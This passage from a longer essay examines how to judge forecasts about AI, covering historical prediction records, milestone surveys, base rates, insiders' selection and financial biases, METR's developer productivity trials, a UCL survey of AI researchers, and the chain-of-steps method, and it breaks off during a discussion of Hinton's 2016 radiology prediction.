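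Simon's predictions about work have a better reputation. In a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", he tried to describe the firm of 1985. He reasoned that employers would give computers the tasks in which computers had the largest lead over people. If computers did arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but took dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers, an employer would have fewer bookkeepers per thousand employees and more stenographers, even though computers outperformed both.

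From this he expected people to move out of routine work into maintenance, design, management and personal services, and managers to spend less time supervising. He also thought eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace than reasoning. The economist Langlois judged in 2002 that the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well", and saw in it an early picture of the service economy.

Simon predicted jobs better than technology. His technical timetable was wrong, but his jobs forecast held up because it depended on which tasks machines would do *relatively* well, and he ranked those roughly correctly. The jobs forecast was also easier to get right, because it mostly gave directions of change rather than quantities. Langlois is a sympathetic judge of it, since he builds his own theory on Simon's principle.

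When Simon gave a number, he missed badly. He expected average family income to reach $28,000, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century, according to a passage reposted in Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013). American prices rose a little more than fivefold between 1966 and 2000, so that is about $150,000 in 2000 dollars, more than twice the average American family's income that year. The economist Robert Heilbroner scoffed at the forecast at the time. He extended Simon's assumed growth of 3 per cent a year until the average family had $224,000 a century later, and thought that demand would reach a ceiling by then or much sooner. Simon's figure was too high, but demand had not reached a ceiling by 2000.

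### Ninety-five predictions of when AI would arrive

A larger collection of predictions should give a steadier base rate than a few famous quotations. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, searched for published predictions. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 that gave a date for the creation of AI in their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI*. They reported that experts contradicted one another considerably, that the most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed forecasts.

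The comparison of experts with non-experts rests on a spreadsheet mistake, which Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. At least one of the groups they compared mixed experts who gave no reasons with non-experts who relied on experts, according to *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, a post by AI Impacts, the research group that Grace leads. In an edited version of the same data, AI Impacts (2015) found that researchers working on general AI were substantially more optimistic than other AI researchers, so people's backgrounds do seem to affect the dates they give. The claim that experts do no better than laypeople is unsupported, but it has not been refuted, and whether experts' dates are more accurate is still unknown.

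The comparison with past failures has a different flaw, because by 2012 a prediction could have failed only if its date had already passed. If one forecast from 1980 had predicted AI in 2000 and another had predicted it in 2060, only the first would be in the failed group in 2012. That group consists of short-range forecasts because of how it is selected, so their average distance into the future cannot show how optimistic forecasters used to be. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the same objection, that comparing failed predictions with all predictions does not compare the past with the present.

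When AI Impacts compared predictions by date, the six earliest, from pioneers who spoke in public, were unusually optimistic. All six predicted AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so with probability (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 per cent.

A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27 per cent expected this within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50. MIRI thinks the group "did pretty well", and the largest share, about four in ten, did avoid naming a date that was too early. The people who volunteered dates, by contrast, were wrong every time.

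MIRI's collection is similarly biased toward people who were easy to find. Muehlhauser traced 46 of 65 forecasts by individuals to the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Searchers who knew different people might have found quite different forecasts.

### Milestones that arrived early

Researchers have also erred in the opposite direction. In 2016 Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 specific milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. In early 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their median dates with what had happened. Machines wrote simple Python programs five years earlier than predicted and gave good answers to open-ended factual questions four years earlier. AI won at poker in 2019 and wrote school essays in 2023, both on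 time. But robots still could not fold laundry as well as people, and no program could beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, although the predicted dates for both had passed.

Alexander counts six milestones early and six late, and concludes that the researchers had no consistent bias. His table has eight that were late or overdue, though three of those came within a year of their dates. In a later table, he also marks two of the six early milestones, transcribing accented speech and building a 3D model from a video, as not yet achieved. All six had a median date of 2026. Nine others with the same date had not arrived by 2023, when it was too soon to call them late. A count made before the deadline includes the early arrivals but leaves out the possible failures, which is the reverse of the flaw in Armstrong and Sotala's group of failed predictions.

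Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with a mostly new group of researchers, and their forecasts look much worse. By 2023, nine milestones had arrived before their median dates and none after, but every median date was 2024 or later, so none could have been late yet. The stronger evidence is that the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving so early. Some had already happened when Grace asked about them. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, met five milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years away.

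Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. If researchers always predict that a fairly hard problem will take six years, they will be nearly right when it takes seven but far off when it takes one. The data partly support him, since the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later over the six years between surveys. On hard mathematics, however, researchers moved their dates much earlier, from 2066 to 2037 for publishable new theorems and from 2051 to 2027 for matching the best students in the Putnam competition. Anyone using this record now should regrade it first, because AI has probably progressed in mathematics faster than even the revised dates implied.

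### Two base rates for one claim

An AI executive might predict that by 2030 software will be able to do everything a junior accountant does. Dates in this field are rough, so we can allow an extra year. What is the base rate for such predictions coming true?

One reasonable class is the six early public predictions in AI Impacts' data. Like the executive, their makers were claiming that machines would take on the whole range of what a person does, and they were speaking in public. None of the six came true. Since six failures do not make a seventh certain, forecasters often use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the successes and two to the total:

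(0 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 12.5 per cent

Another reasonable class is the 2016 milestones, because accountancy is a limited set of tasks and the forecasters were modern researchers. To avoid counting early arrivals selectively, take only the eight milestones with a median date no later than 2021, for which the year's grace had run out when Alexander graded them. Poker was on time. Sorting long lists, answering factual questions and grouping unfamiliar objects were each late by a year or less. StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and laundry all missed. That makes four successes in eight:

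(4 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 50 per cent

A forecaster would therefore start at 12.5 or 50 per cent for the same claim, depending on what they think it resembles. Neither class is obviously wrong, because a junior accountant's job is much broader than poker and much narrower than all human work. Someone who gave the two classes equal weight would start at about 31 per cent. Without the year's grace, only one of the eight milestones would count as a success, and their base rate would fall to 20 per cent.

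The forecaster should choose the reference class, and write down why, before counting. Otherwise it is too easy to try several and keep the one that agrees with a view they already hold. An executive who claims 80 per cent needs to explain why that figure differs from either starting point. Both classes contain only forecasts of capability, so neither can be used to estimate the chance that firms would hire fewer accountants.

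### Collections of failures, and of successes

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists dated forecasts from 1958 onwards, with the reason each was wrong. As a reference class, it can't show how often forecasts come true, because it sorts them only into "Closed (falsified)" and "Open", with no category for those that came true. An archive of 50 failures would look the same whether people had made 60 predictions, of which 17 per cent came true, or 600, of which 92 per cent did.

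The compilers' grading is also questionable. They list the disputed *Life* quotation as Minsky's failed prediction for 1978, without mentioning that he denied it. They assign a 2021 deadline to Andrew Ng's remark that AI could automate one-second mental tasks "either now or in the near future", which gave no date. They mark the investor Vinod Khosla wrong partly because the number of doctors grew, although he had predicted that technology would replace 80 per cent of what doctors *do*. The archive is still useful for studying how predictions go wrong, as long as nobody uses its total to calculate a failure rate.

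Collections of successful predictions have the same defect. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews describes acquaintances who staked their careers on AI becoming hugely important. He thought this was a bad bet, and admits that it succeeded beyond anything he had imagined. Critics' errors like his belong in the record as much as Simon's do. But his examples include a co-founder of Anthropic and the founder of a leading safety group, who are easier to remember than people who bet as heavily on other technologies and lost.

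Collecting forecasts before anyone knows the answers lets readers eventually count hits as well as misses. The blogger jessicata includes forecasts that have not yet come due in *2025 in AI predictions*. Older forecasts rarely allow such a count. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much, because the forecasts were often too vague to judge and the facts needed to check the precise ones could be hard to find.

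### Whether a new kind of technology has a reference class

Many insiders would reject using earlier predictions as a starting point. They argue that a machine that can do research might invent its own successors, which steam engines and computers did not do. If nothing like it has ever existed, past cases offer no guide to how fast it will arrive or what it will change.

However, the cases in these classes are people's predictions, which can be similar even when the machines differ. For example, past forecasters also believed that their time was different. Minsky believed in 1967 that he was living through a "new technological revolution", and Good expected machines to take over all the problems of science. They had a good case that computers were unlike anything before them, but their dates were still wrong.

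This reply only partly answers the objection. Today's systems can do much of what the pioneers only hoped for, and the 2022 survey suggests that researchers had recently become too cautious. A forecaster who thinks the old record is misleading can reasonably give it less weight, but should say which difference matters and in which direction it shifts the forecast. For example, if AI speeds up AI research, that is a reason to expect new capabilities sooner, but a much weaker reason to expect law firms to change their hiring sooner.

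The samples are also very small, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They are somewhat encouraged that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which they regard as independent methods, have all moved towards earlier dates. But these methods may be less independent than that, since survey respondents, market traders and modellers all see the same new systems appear.

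Fisher and Severini (2025) go further in *Making AI Inevitable*, arguing that disputes over whether general AI will transform society are best understood as subjective, philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than objective disagreements about the technology. That describes the choice between 12.5 and 50 per cent quite well, since the arithmetic behind both figures is sound and the dispute is over which part of the past the present resembles. But evidence can still change the minds of people who disagree about the past. Someone who thinks AI resembles electrification should expect different things of accountancy firms in 2028 than someone who thinks AI has no precedent, and both can write down their expectations now.

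## Allowing for the forecaster's position

A forecaster's job may affect which part of the past they compare with the present. Insiders chose to work on AI, earn money from it, often need an employer's permission to publish, and use AI products every day. Any of these can bias a forecast, and the remedies differ.

### Who joins the field

People's views about AI depend partly on what they know and partly on things that have little to do with AI, such as a hopeful temperament or a particular reading of history. Those who expect fast progress are more likely to make AI their career. Researchers as a group will then expect faster progress than equally well-informed people in other jobs, even if all of them are honest and nobody changes their mind after joining. AI Impacts makes this argument in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. The same effect should occur within the field, because researchers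 who think general AI is close are more likely to work on it.

Differences in who joins the field can greatly skew opinion within it. Suppose that 30 per cent of 10,000 equally informed people believe that AI will transform office work within ten years. If 5 per cent of the believers join the field but only 1 per cent of the others do, the field gains 150 believers and 70 others. A journalist who interviewed only these insiders would find that about 68 per cent hold the belief, compared with 30 per cent of the original group.

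A reader who knew that believers were five times as likely to join could correct for the distortion. The odds among insiders are 150 to 70, or about 2.1 to 1. Dividing by five gives 0.43 to 1, which is 30 per cent again. Nobody knows the real ratio, so it is safer to try several. If believers were only twice as likely to join, the same 68 per cent among insiders would mean that about 52 per cent of informed people shared the belief.

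AI Impacts looked for this bias in MIRI's collection of predictions and found that general-AI researchers typically expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. The other AI researchers expected it sooner than people outside the field, though those samples were small. AI and general-AI researchers made 29 of the 41 statements dated from 2000 onwards, so an average of published predictions leans towards their view.

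However, people who work on general AI may expect it sooner because they know more about it. AI Impacts accepts that expertise or wishful thinking could explain the gaps, and treats the size of the gaps as a rough upper limit on the selection bias. To separate selection from learning, researchers could ask students for their forecasts before they choose a field and again five years later. If the students who went into AI were already more optimistic than the others, that part of the gap would come from selection. Any later change might come from learning or from spending five years among optimistic colleagues.

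The argument applies only to forecasts that rest on personal judgment. If an insider publishes a calculation, other people can check each step, so the insider's reasons for going into AI matter less. One correction is therefore to ask for the calculation. Another is to ask the same question of superforecasters, who did not choose AI as a career.

People who expect AI to have large social effects, good or bad, are probably more likely to join the field. Someone who hopes AI will end poverty has a reason to work at a laboratory, as does someone who fears it will end civilisation and wants to prevent that. People who expect it to matter about as much as the spreadsheet have less reason to join. Agreement among insiders that AI will change society enormously is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

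### Money and permission to publish

AI companies raise money by persuading investors that their systems will soon do valuable work, so their leaders gain when people believe forecasts of rapid progress. Many employees own shares and have a similar interest, which depends on when they sell as well as how much they own. An employee who plans to sell next spring gains if buyers believe the forecast then and loses nothing if it fails in 2031, while someone who cannot sell until 2031 has more reason to care whether it comes true.

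Sarma and colleagues view financial stakes more favourably and count capital investment as informed bets by people with something to lose. That seems right for money people spend. A company that builds a data centre must expect customers, whereas its chief executive can predict anything in an interview without risking any money. But the company's spending shows very little about which workers will lose their jobs. The RAND researchers also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

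We also cannot tell from a financial interest which way a forecast leans. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would suit it. OpenAI has faced the opposite accusation, that it plays down harm to workers. Both accusations appear in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a WIRED investigation published that December.

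The OpenAI case is about what the company lets its researchers publish. Tom Cunningham, an economist on its economic research team, left in September 2025. According to WIRED's sources, he wrote in a farewell message that the team was caught between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one colleague also left. Anonymous sources said the company had become more reluctant to publish work on harms such as job losses and preferred favorable findings, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

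OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but also had to take responsibility for outcomes as the "leading actor" in AI.

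The company's reply does not settle the question, because OpenAI could hire more economists and still hold back some of their findings. The accusation also has gaps, since much of it comes from unnamed people and eWeek identifies no paper that OpenAI blocked.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, made a milder complaint when he left in October 2024. eWeek quotes only his remark that it had become hard to publish on all the topics important to him. His own account, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, is more balanced. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but the limits had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, because he had tried to be impartial about his employer and was sure he had not entirely succeeded. His evidence is relevant to the economists' case because they had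 belonged to his group until shortly before he left.

A company can mislead readers this way without publishing anything false. Suppose its economists complete ten studies. Five find that AI helps workers and five find that it harms them. If the company releases all five favourable studies and two of the others, 71 per cent of the published studies are favourable, compared with 50 per cent of those completed. To detect this, readers would need a list of the studies the team had started, as well as the seven published papers. The company could publish that list before the results came in.

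Another remedy is to involve outside researchers. In 2026 OpenAI invited applications to a programme that supports external research on AI's economic effects. This should help if the researchers are free to publish whatever they find. But OpenAI judges proposals partly by how well they fit the programme's priorities, so it still influences which questions get support.

### Developers who felt faster

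Insiders also forecast from experience. A programmer who finishes in an afternoon what used to take a week may reasonably expect other office workers to do the same soon. But people can be badly wrong about how much time a tool saves them.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20 per cent, but it had added 19 per cent.

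The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent. By contrast, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and found that AI cut their time by about 21 per cent, also with wide uncertainty. Familiarity may explain some of the difference, since developers who know a project well need less help with it. For forecasting, the slowdown itself matters less than the fact that METR's developers still believed, after doing the work, that AI had made them faster.

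METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a range of 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less, with a range of 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both ranges include the possibility that AI made no difference.

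METR does not trust these figures, because of another kind of selection. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did said they held back some tasks. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 5 per cent of the time on five of them and 60 per cent on the rest. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial will measure a saving of 5 per cent, when the average across all ten is about 32. METR concluded that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026 and that the trial probably understated the effect. The 2025 slowdown is out of date as a description of current tools.

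The evidence that people misjudge their own gains has held up better, though it is not decisive. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and they reported a median threefold gain in speed. Their median answer for how much more valuable their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that were hardly worth doing before. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but she would never have built it without AI.

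METR checked the claims of the seven people who reported the largest gains in value, tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public results for only two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Enthusiasts may be overrepresented, because METR found most participants through GitHub, academic directories, X and its own staff and their networks, and only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied.

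Programmers may also overlook the extra work their use of AI creates for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that the analytics company Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers and found that individual gains persisted. But the time spent reviewing code, the bugs per developer and the failures per change to the code all grew several times faster than the gains. A programmer who counts only her own hours will not notice the extra time a colleague spends checking her work. The same could happen in a law firm if a junior lawyer drafts faster but a partner takes longer to review the drafts.

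The error in self-reports surely varies with the tool and the task, so subtracting 39 percentage points from every one would be too crude a correction. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity instead of the workers. A forecaster should prefer measurements where they exist, provided they measure the right thing. Google's chief executive reported in 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code. That count is more reliable than a feeling, but it does not measure how much more Google's engineers get done.

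### The certainty trough

MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that people one step away from a technology, such as managers and committed users, are more certain about it than its makers. Makers tend to be fairly uncertain because they know about the awkward compromises and failed tests, while managers and users see the finished product without most of the doubts. Uncertainty rises again among people who are far from the technology or hostile to it. MacKenzie therefore calls it an oversimplification to assume that the people closest to a technology trust it most and those who know nothing about it fear it. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, the confident group sits in the trough that gives the idea its name.

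If this holds for AI, the confident forecasts of executives, investors and consultants should be discounted more than the hesitant ones of researchers. But it is hard to judge how far someone is from the research. Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, had trouble separating the producers of knowledge from its users, because several groups contributed to each model. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting their models' faults. People who build a model may be too attached or too close to it to be its best judges.

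The same complication arises in AI, where a laboratory's chief executive may be a former researcher who now hears most results second-hand. For social forecasts, the distances may even reverse, because an AI researcher is close to the model but far from the hospital ward, where nurses and administrators know which new systems fail and why. The trough gives some reason to expect AI researchers to be cautious about their models and overconfident about hospitals.

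### A survey of 4,260 AI researchers

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) made the largest recent attempt to find out what ordinary AI researchers think about society. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they wanted to know whether a few prominent people represented the field. They objected to earlier surveys, including the 2023 survey of AI authors, that treated researchers as forecasters and asked for dates and probabilities, so they asked about attitudes instead.

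The survey team collected 165,226 authors' names from papers posted to an online archive in four AI-related subjects between January 2020 and February 2024, then emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey was in English and ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and respondents were not paid. The team reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of those, 5,318 finished, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent of the people invited. Low rates are common in such surveys, and nobody can tell how the rest would have answered.

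#### Benefits and risks

Researchers were much more positive about AI than the public was. Among researchers, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the figures were 57 and 28 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives at all, compared with 36 per cent of the public.

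The two groups agreed far more about harms. Both ranked disinformation, the use of personal data without consent and cybercrime highest. Among researchers, 77, 65 and 59 per cent respectively chose these harms (Tech Brew, 2025). The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in 92 countries and the public sample was British, though the team found no substantial differences between the British researchers and the others. Public opinion may also have changed since 2023. More recent research by King's College London found widespread fear of AI's effects on jobs and society in every group it studied.

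Selection would produce the gap on benefits, since few people spend a career on something they consider useless, but so would expertise. Another survey that the UCL team describes, by Bao and colleagues, fits the idea that the field attracts people who expect large effects, good or bad. In that survey, 41 per cent of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public, and only 9.5 per cent were sceptical, compared with 25 per cent of the public.

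#### What worried researchers most

The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. The most common worry was malicious use, at only 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction, accounted for 3.4 per cent.

The UCL team presents the last figure, rounded to 3 per cent, as a corrective to public debate. The figure suggests that the most alarming forecasts get more attention than their support among researchers justifies. It doesn't mean that researchers think the danger is negligible, since a person who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance might still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

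The size of a category also depends on how finely the coders divide the answers. The team combines malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use into one group of nearly 25 per cent, but leaves existential risk on its own at 3 per cent. Adding the neighbouring categories of alignment and control (4.0), advanced AI (2.0) and disempowerment (1.0) would raise existential risk to about 10 per cent, or somewhat less if some answers were counted in more than one category. Karanam, the survey's main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure is incomplete, that more people mentioned alignment, and that personal judgment shaped the categories.

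#### Employers and beliefs

Researchers in companies and universities gave broadly similar answers, which suggests that money doesn't determine their opinions. Company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and almost none of them named environmental damage. But they were also more likely to name hype (7 per cent against 4) or jobs (9 against 7) as their biggest worry, and neither reflects well on their employers. Among company researchers, 43 per cent wanted companies to train AI only on material whose creators had given explicit permission, close to the 47 per cent in universities. Karanam found that the same share of each group named existential risk.

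Beliefs about AGI divided researchers more sharply than employers did. Just over half, 51 per cent, thought AGI was inevitable, while 24 per cent disagreed. Among those who disagreed, 10 per cent worried most about hype, compared with 2 per cent of those who thought AGI inevitable. For existential risk and alignment the figures were 1 and 5 per cent. People who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. (The same p-value, 0.00002, appears beside three gaps of different sizes, which looks like a slip, so the percentages are a safer guide than the significance tests.)

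These figures suggest that knowing what a researcher believes about AGI is more useful than knowing who pays them. But they don't rule out bias at the companies, because an employee who risks little by answering a survey may risk a lot by publishing a finding that is awkward for their employer.

#### Whether the survey supports the certainty trough

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", and that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it. The results give little support for this because the team reports no measure of how certain each person was. The survey found that researchers disagree, but they would also disagree if half were sure of one thing and half were sure of the opposite.

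The survey also lacks the comparison groups needed to test the trough, because it covered only researchers and not people one step away, such as executives, investors and corporate customers. The team asked respondents how far their jobs involved AI, which could have separated closer researchers from more distant ones, but reports no difference in certainty between them. On the nearest thing to a measure of uncertainty in the results, researchers appeared more certain than the public, not less. Asked about training data, 5 per cent of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25 per cent of the public. That question concerns policy, however, so it is weak evidence about confidence in the technology.

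A better test would be to ask model developers, their executives and the firms that buy their products what share of junior accounting work AI will do in 2030, with each person answering as a range. If MacKenzie's pattern holds, the executives and buyers should give narrower ranges than the developers.

#### Who and what the survey missed

The researchers answered the survey in mid-2024, before programmers widely adopted tools that carry out long tasks by themselves and almost a year before Amodei's warning about office jobs. The share who worried most about jobs, then 7 per cent, might be larger now. More than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest included public-sector staff as well as people in companies. The team found respondents through their papers, so it could not reach insiders who publish nothing. The results therefore describe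 academic researchers much better than the staff of the leading laboratories, who make many of the best-known forecasts.

The survey also gives a reason for caution about researchers' social forecasts. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) reports that researchers want AI to reflect human values but pay no attention to social science. Researchers who ignore work on how organisations and labour markets change are likely to forecast those changes from intuition.

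### The critics' own positions

Critics of AI forecasts also select themselves. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of informed people doubted that AI would transform office work within ten years. If doubters are five times as likely as believers to become public critics, about 92 per cent of the critics will be doubters. Their near-unanimity would be as misleading as the insiders' two-to-one majority. AI Impacts makes a similar allowance. It expects people outside the field to be somewhat too pessimistic about progress, but less biased than the optimistic insiders, because the outside group is much larger.

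Critics have incentives as well. A professor who has written a book on why AI is overrated has a reputation to protect, and journalists like to quote someone who will contradict an executive. Brundage thinks that both commercial and academic incentives skew work on forecasting AI progress. Leaving a company doesn't make someone neutral either, since a former employee may still own shares or bear a grudge. According to METR's staff profile *Tom Cunningham*, the economist who left OpenAI now works for METR, whose best-known result embarrassed AI's promoters. Readers who discount OpenAI's statements for self-interest should know this, though it is no reason to doubt his account.

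People who warn of catastrophe receive similar scrutiny. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has taken money from Effective Altruism Funds, part of a movement whose backers have supported campaigns on extinction risk. It also reports that some researchers think this influenced the wording of AI Impacts' surveys. The suspicion is reasonable, and readers can check it by reading the survey questions. But AI Impacts has also argued that researchers' dates for human-level AI are probably decades too early, which would not help anyone trying to create urgency.

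The UCL team also has a position. Its members work at a centre for responsible innovation, their funding came through a project on public voices in AI, and they conclude that the public should have more say. In their introduction, they call existential risks speculative. None of this changes the answers they collected, but it may help explain why they merged the misuse categories but kept the catastrophe categories separate.

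People who know about a bias can overcorrect for it. In METR's 2026 survey, the organisation's own staff reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group. They knew that developers had overestimated their gains in 2025. METR weakly favours the view that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but accepts that they may instead have overcorrected, or may do work in which AI helps less.

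### What a motive can and cannot show

A forecaster's motive affects only how much weight to give their word, not whether the forecast is right. An executive who owns shares can be right about the labour market, and a critic with a book to sell can be right that the executive is exaggerating.

Suppose a reader gives a forecast a 20 per cent chance of being true before hearing an executive endorse it. If the executive would endorse it whether or not it were true, the endorsement adds no information, and the reader should stay at 20 per cent. Dropping to 5 per cent because the executive is self-interested would be a mistake. If the executive would endorse a true forecast 90 per cent of the time and a false one 60 per cent of the time, the endorsement multiplies the odds of 1 to 4 by 1.5, which raises the probability to about 27 per cent.

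Testimony against a person's interest can count for much more than testimony that serves it. Suppose a company economist would announce job losses 30 per cent of the time if the forecast were true but only 5 per cent of the time if it were false. Her announcement multiplies the odds that the forecast is true by six, which raises a reader's estimate from 20 to 60 per cent. Control over publication does so much damage because it tends to remove the statements from which readers could learn most.

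Readers don't need to discount an insider's reasons and data once other people can check them. Brundage complains that people often dismiss industry warnings about rapid progress as hype, and he left industry partly so that his own warnings would get a fairer hearing. They should get a fair hearing wherever he works, provided he gives the evidence. An insider might predict that accountancy firms will hire half as many trainees by 2030, and explain which tasks the software will take over and why firms will respond by hiring fewer people. A critic then has to show which step is wrong.

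## Tracing the steps from a technical capability to a social effect

A forecaster can make the steps easier to check by writing them as a chain in which AI systems acquire a capability, organisations deploy it, people change what they do, and the social effect follows. The forecaster then estimates each step's conditional probability, meaning its probability if all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole chain.

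Suppose a forecaster wants to know how likely AI is to make large accountancy firms take on half as many trainees in 2030 as in 2025. She might reason as follows:

1. By 2029, software will be able to do most of a trainee's present work: 80 per cent.
2. If it can, most large firms will use it for that work by 2030: 50 per cent.
3. If they do, they will halve their intake instead of giving trainees other work: 30 per cent.

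0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12

This forecast is about hiring, so the change in behaviour is itself the effect. A forecast of graduate unemployment would need another step, because some rejected applicants would find other work.

Writing the chain out also shows how much each kind of evidence could change the forecast. If a laboratory proved to her that its software could do the work, the probability of that step would rise from 80 to 100 per cent, but the forecast would rise only from 12 to 15 per cent. Evidence that doubled the probability of the hiring step would double the forecast.

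### Why long chains give low answers

The answer can easily be too low, partly because a chain describes only one route to the effect. Firms might halve their intake even if the software could do only a third of a trainee's work, because senior staff who used it needed less help. Partners might also freeze hiring because they expected software that never arrived. If the effect has a 5 per cent chance of happening by another route when the chain breaks, that adds 0.88 × 0.05, or 4.4 percentage points, for a total of about 16 per cent.

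The steps also tend to succeed or fail together. Software that learns accountancy easily will probably be easier to install and trust as well. Conditional probabilities should allow for this, but people often judge each step separately and then multiply. Imagine two equally likely situations. In the favourable one, the three steps have probabilities of 100, 80 and 50 per cent, and in the unfavourable one they have 60, 20 and 10. The averages are 80, 50 and 30, as before, but the correct calculation is:

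0.5 × (1.0 × 0.8 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.206

Multiplying the averages gives 12 per cent when the right answer is about 21.

More steps make the problem worse, because few people like to give any step a probability as high as 98 per cent. Ten steps at 90 per cent each come to a combined probability of 35 per cent, while ten at 98 per cent come to 82 per cent. A critic can therefore make almost any forecast look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

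Chains are still useful, because a fluent story has the opposite fault. Listeners hear about the capability, picture the effect and skip the steps in between. A forecaster can keep to three or four steps, judge how likely each one is assuming the earlier ones have happened, and add an allowance for other routes to the effect. She can then compare the total with an estimate made without the chain, and look for a mistake if the two are far apart.

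### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

One of the best-known insider forecasts left out most of the steps between the technical capability and its social effect. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would do better than the doctors who interpret medical scans. People often leave out his next remark, which appears in *Is the singularity near*, on a website about MRI: "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already." His deadline was 2021, or 2026 at the latest.

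The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and found Hinton's argument compelling. Gans's *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on hospitals, insurers, the demand for scans and how radiologists spend their day, which he knew much less about.

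#### What the systems could do

Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a free model from 2017 that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology, according to Eadicicco's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026).

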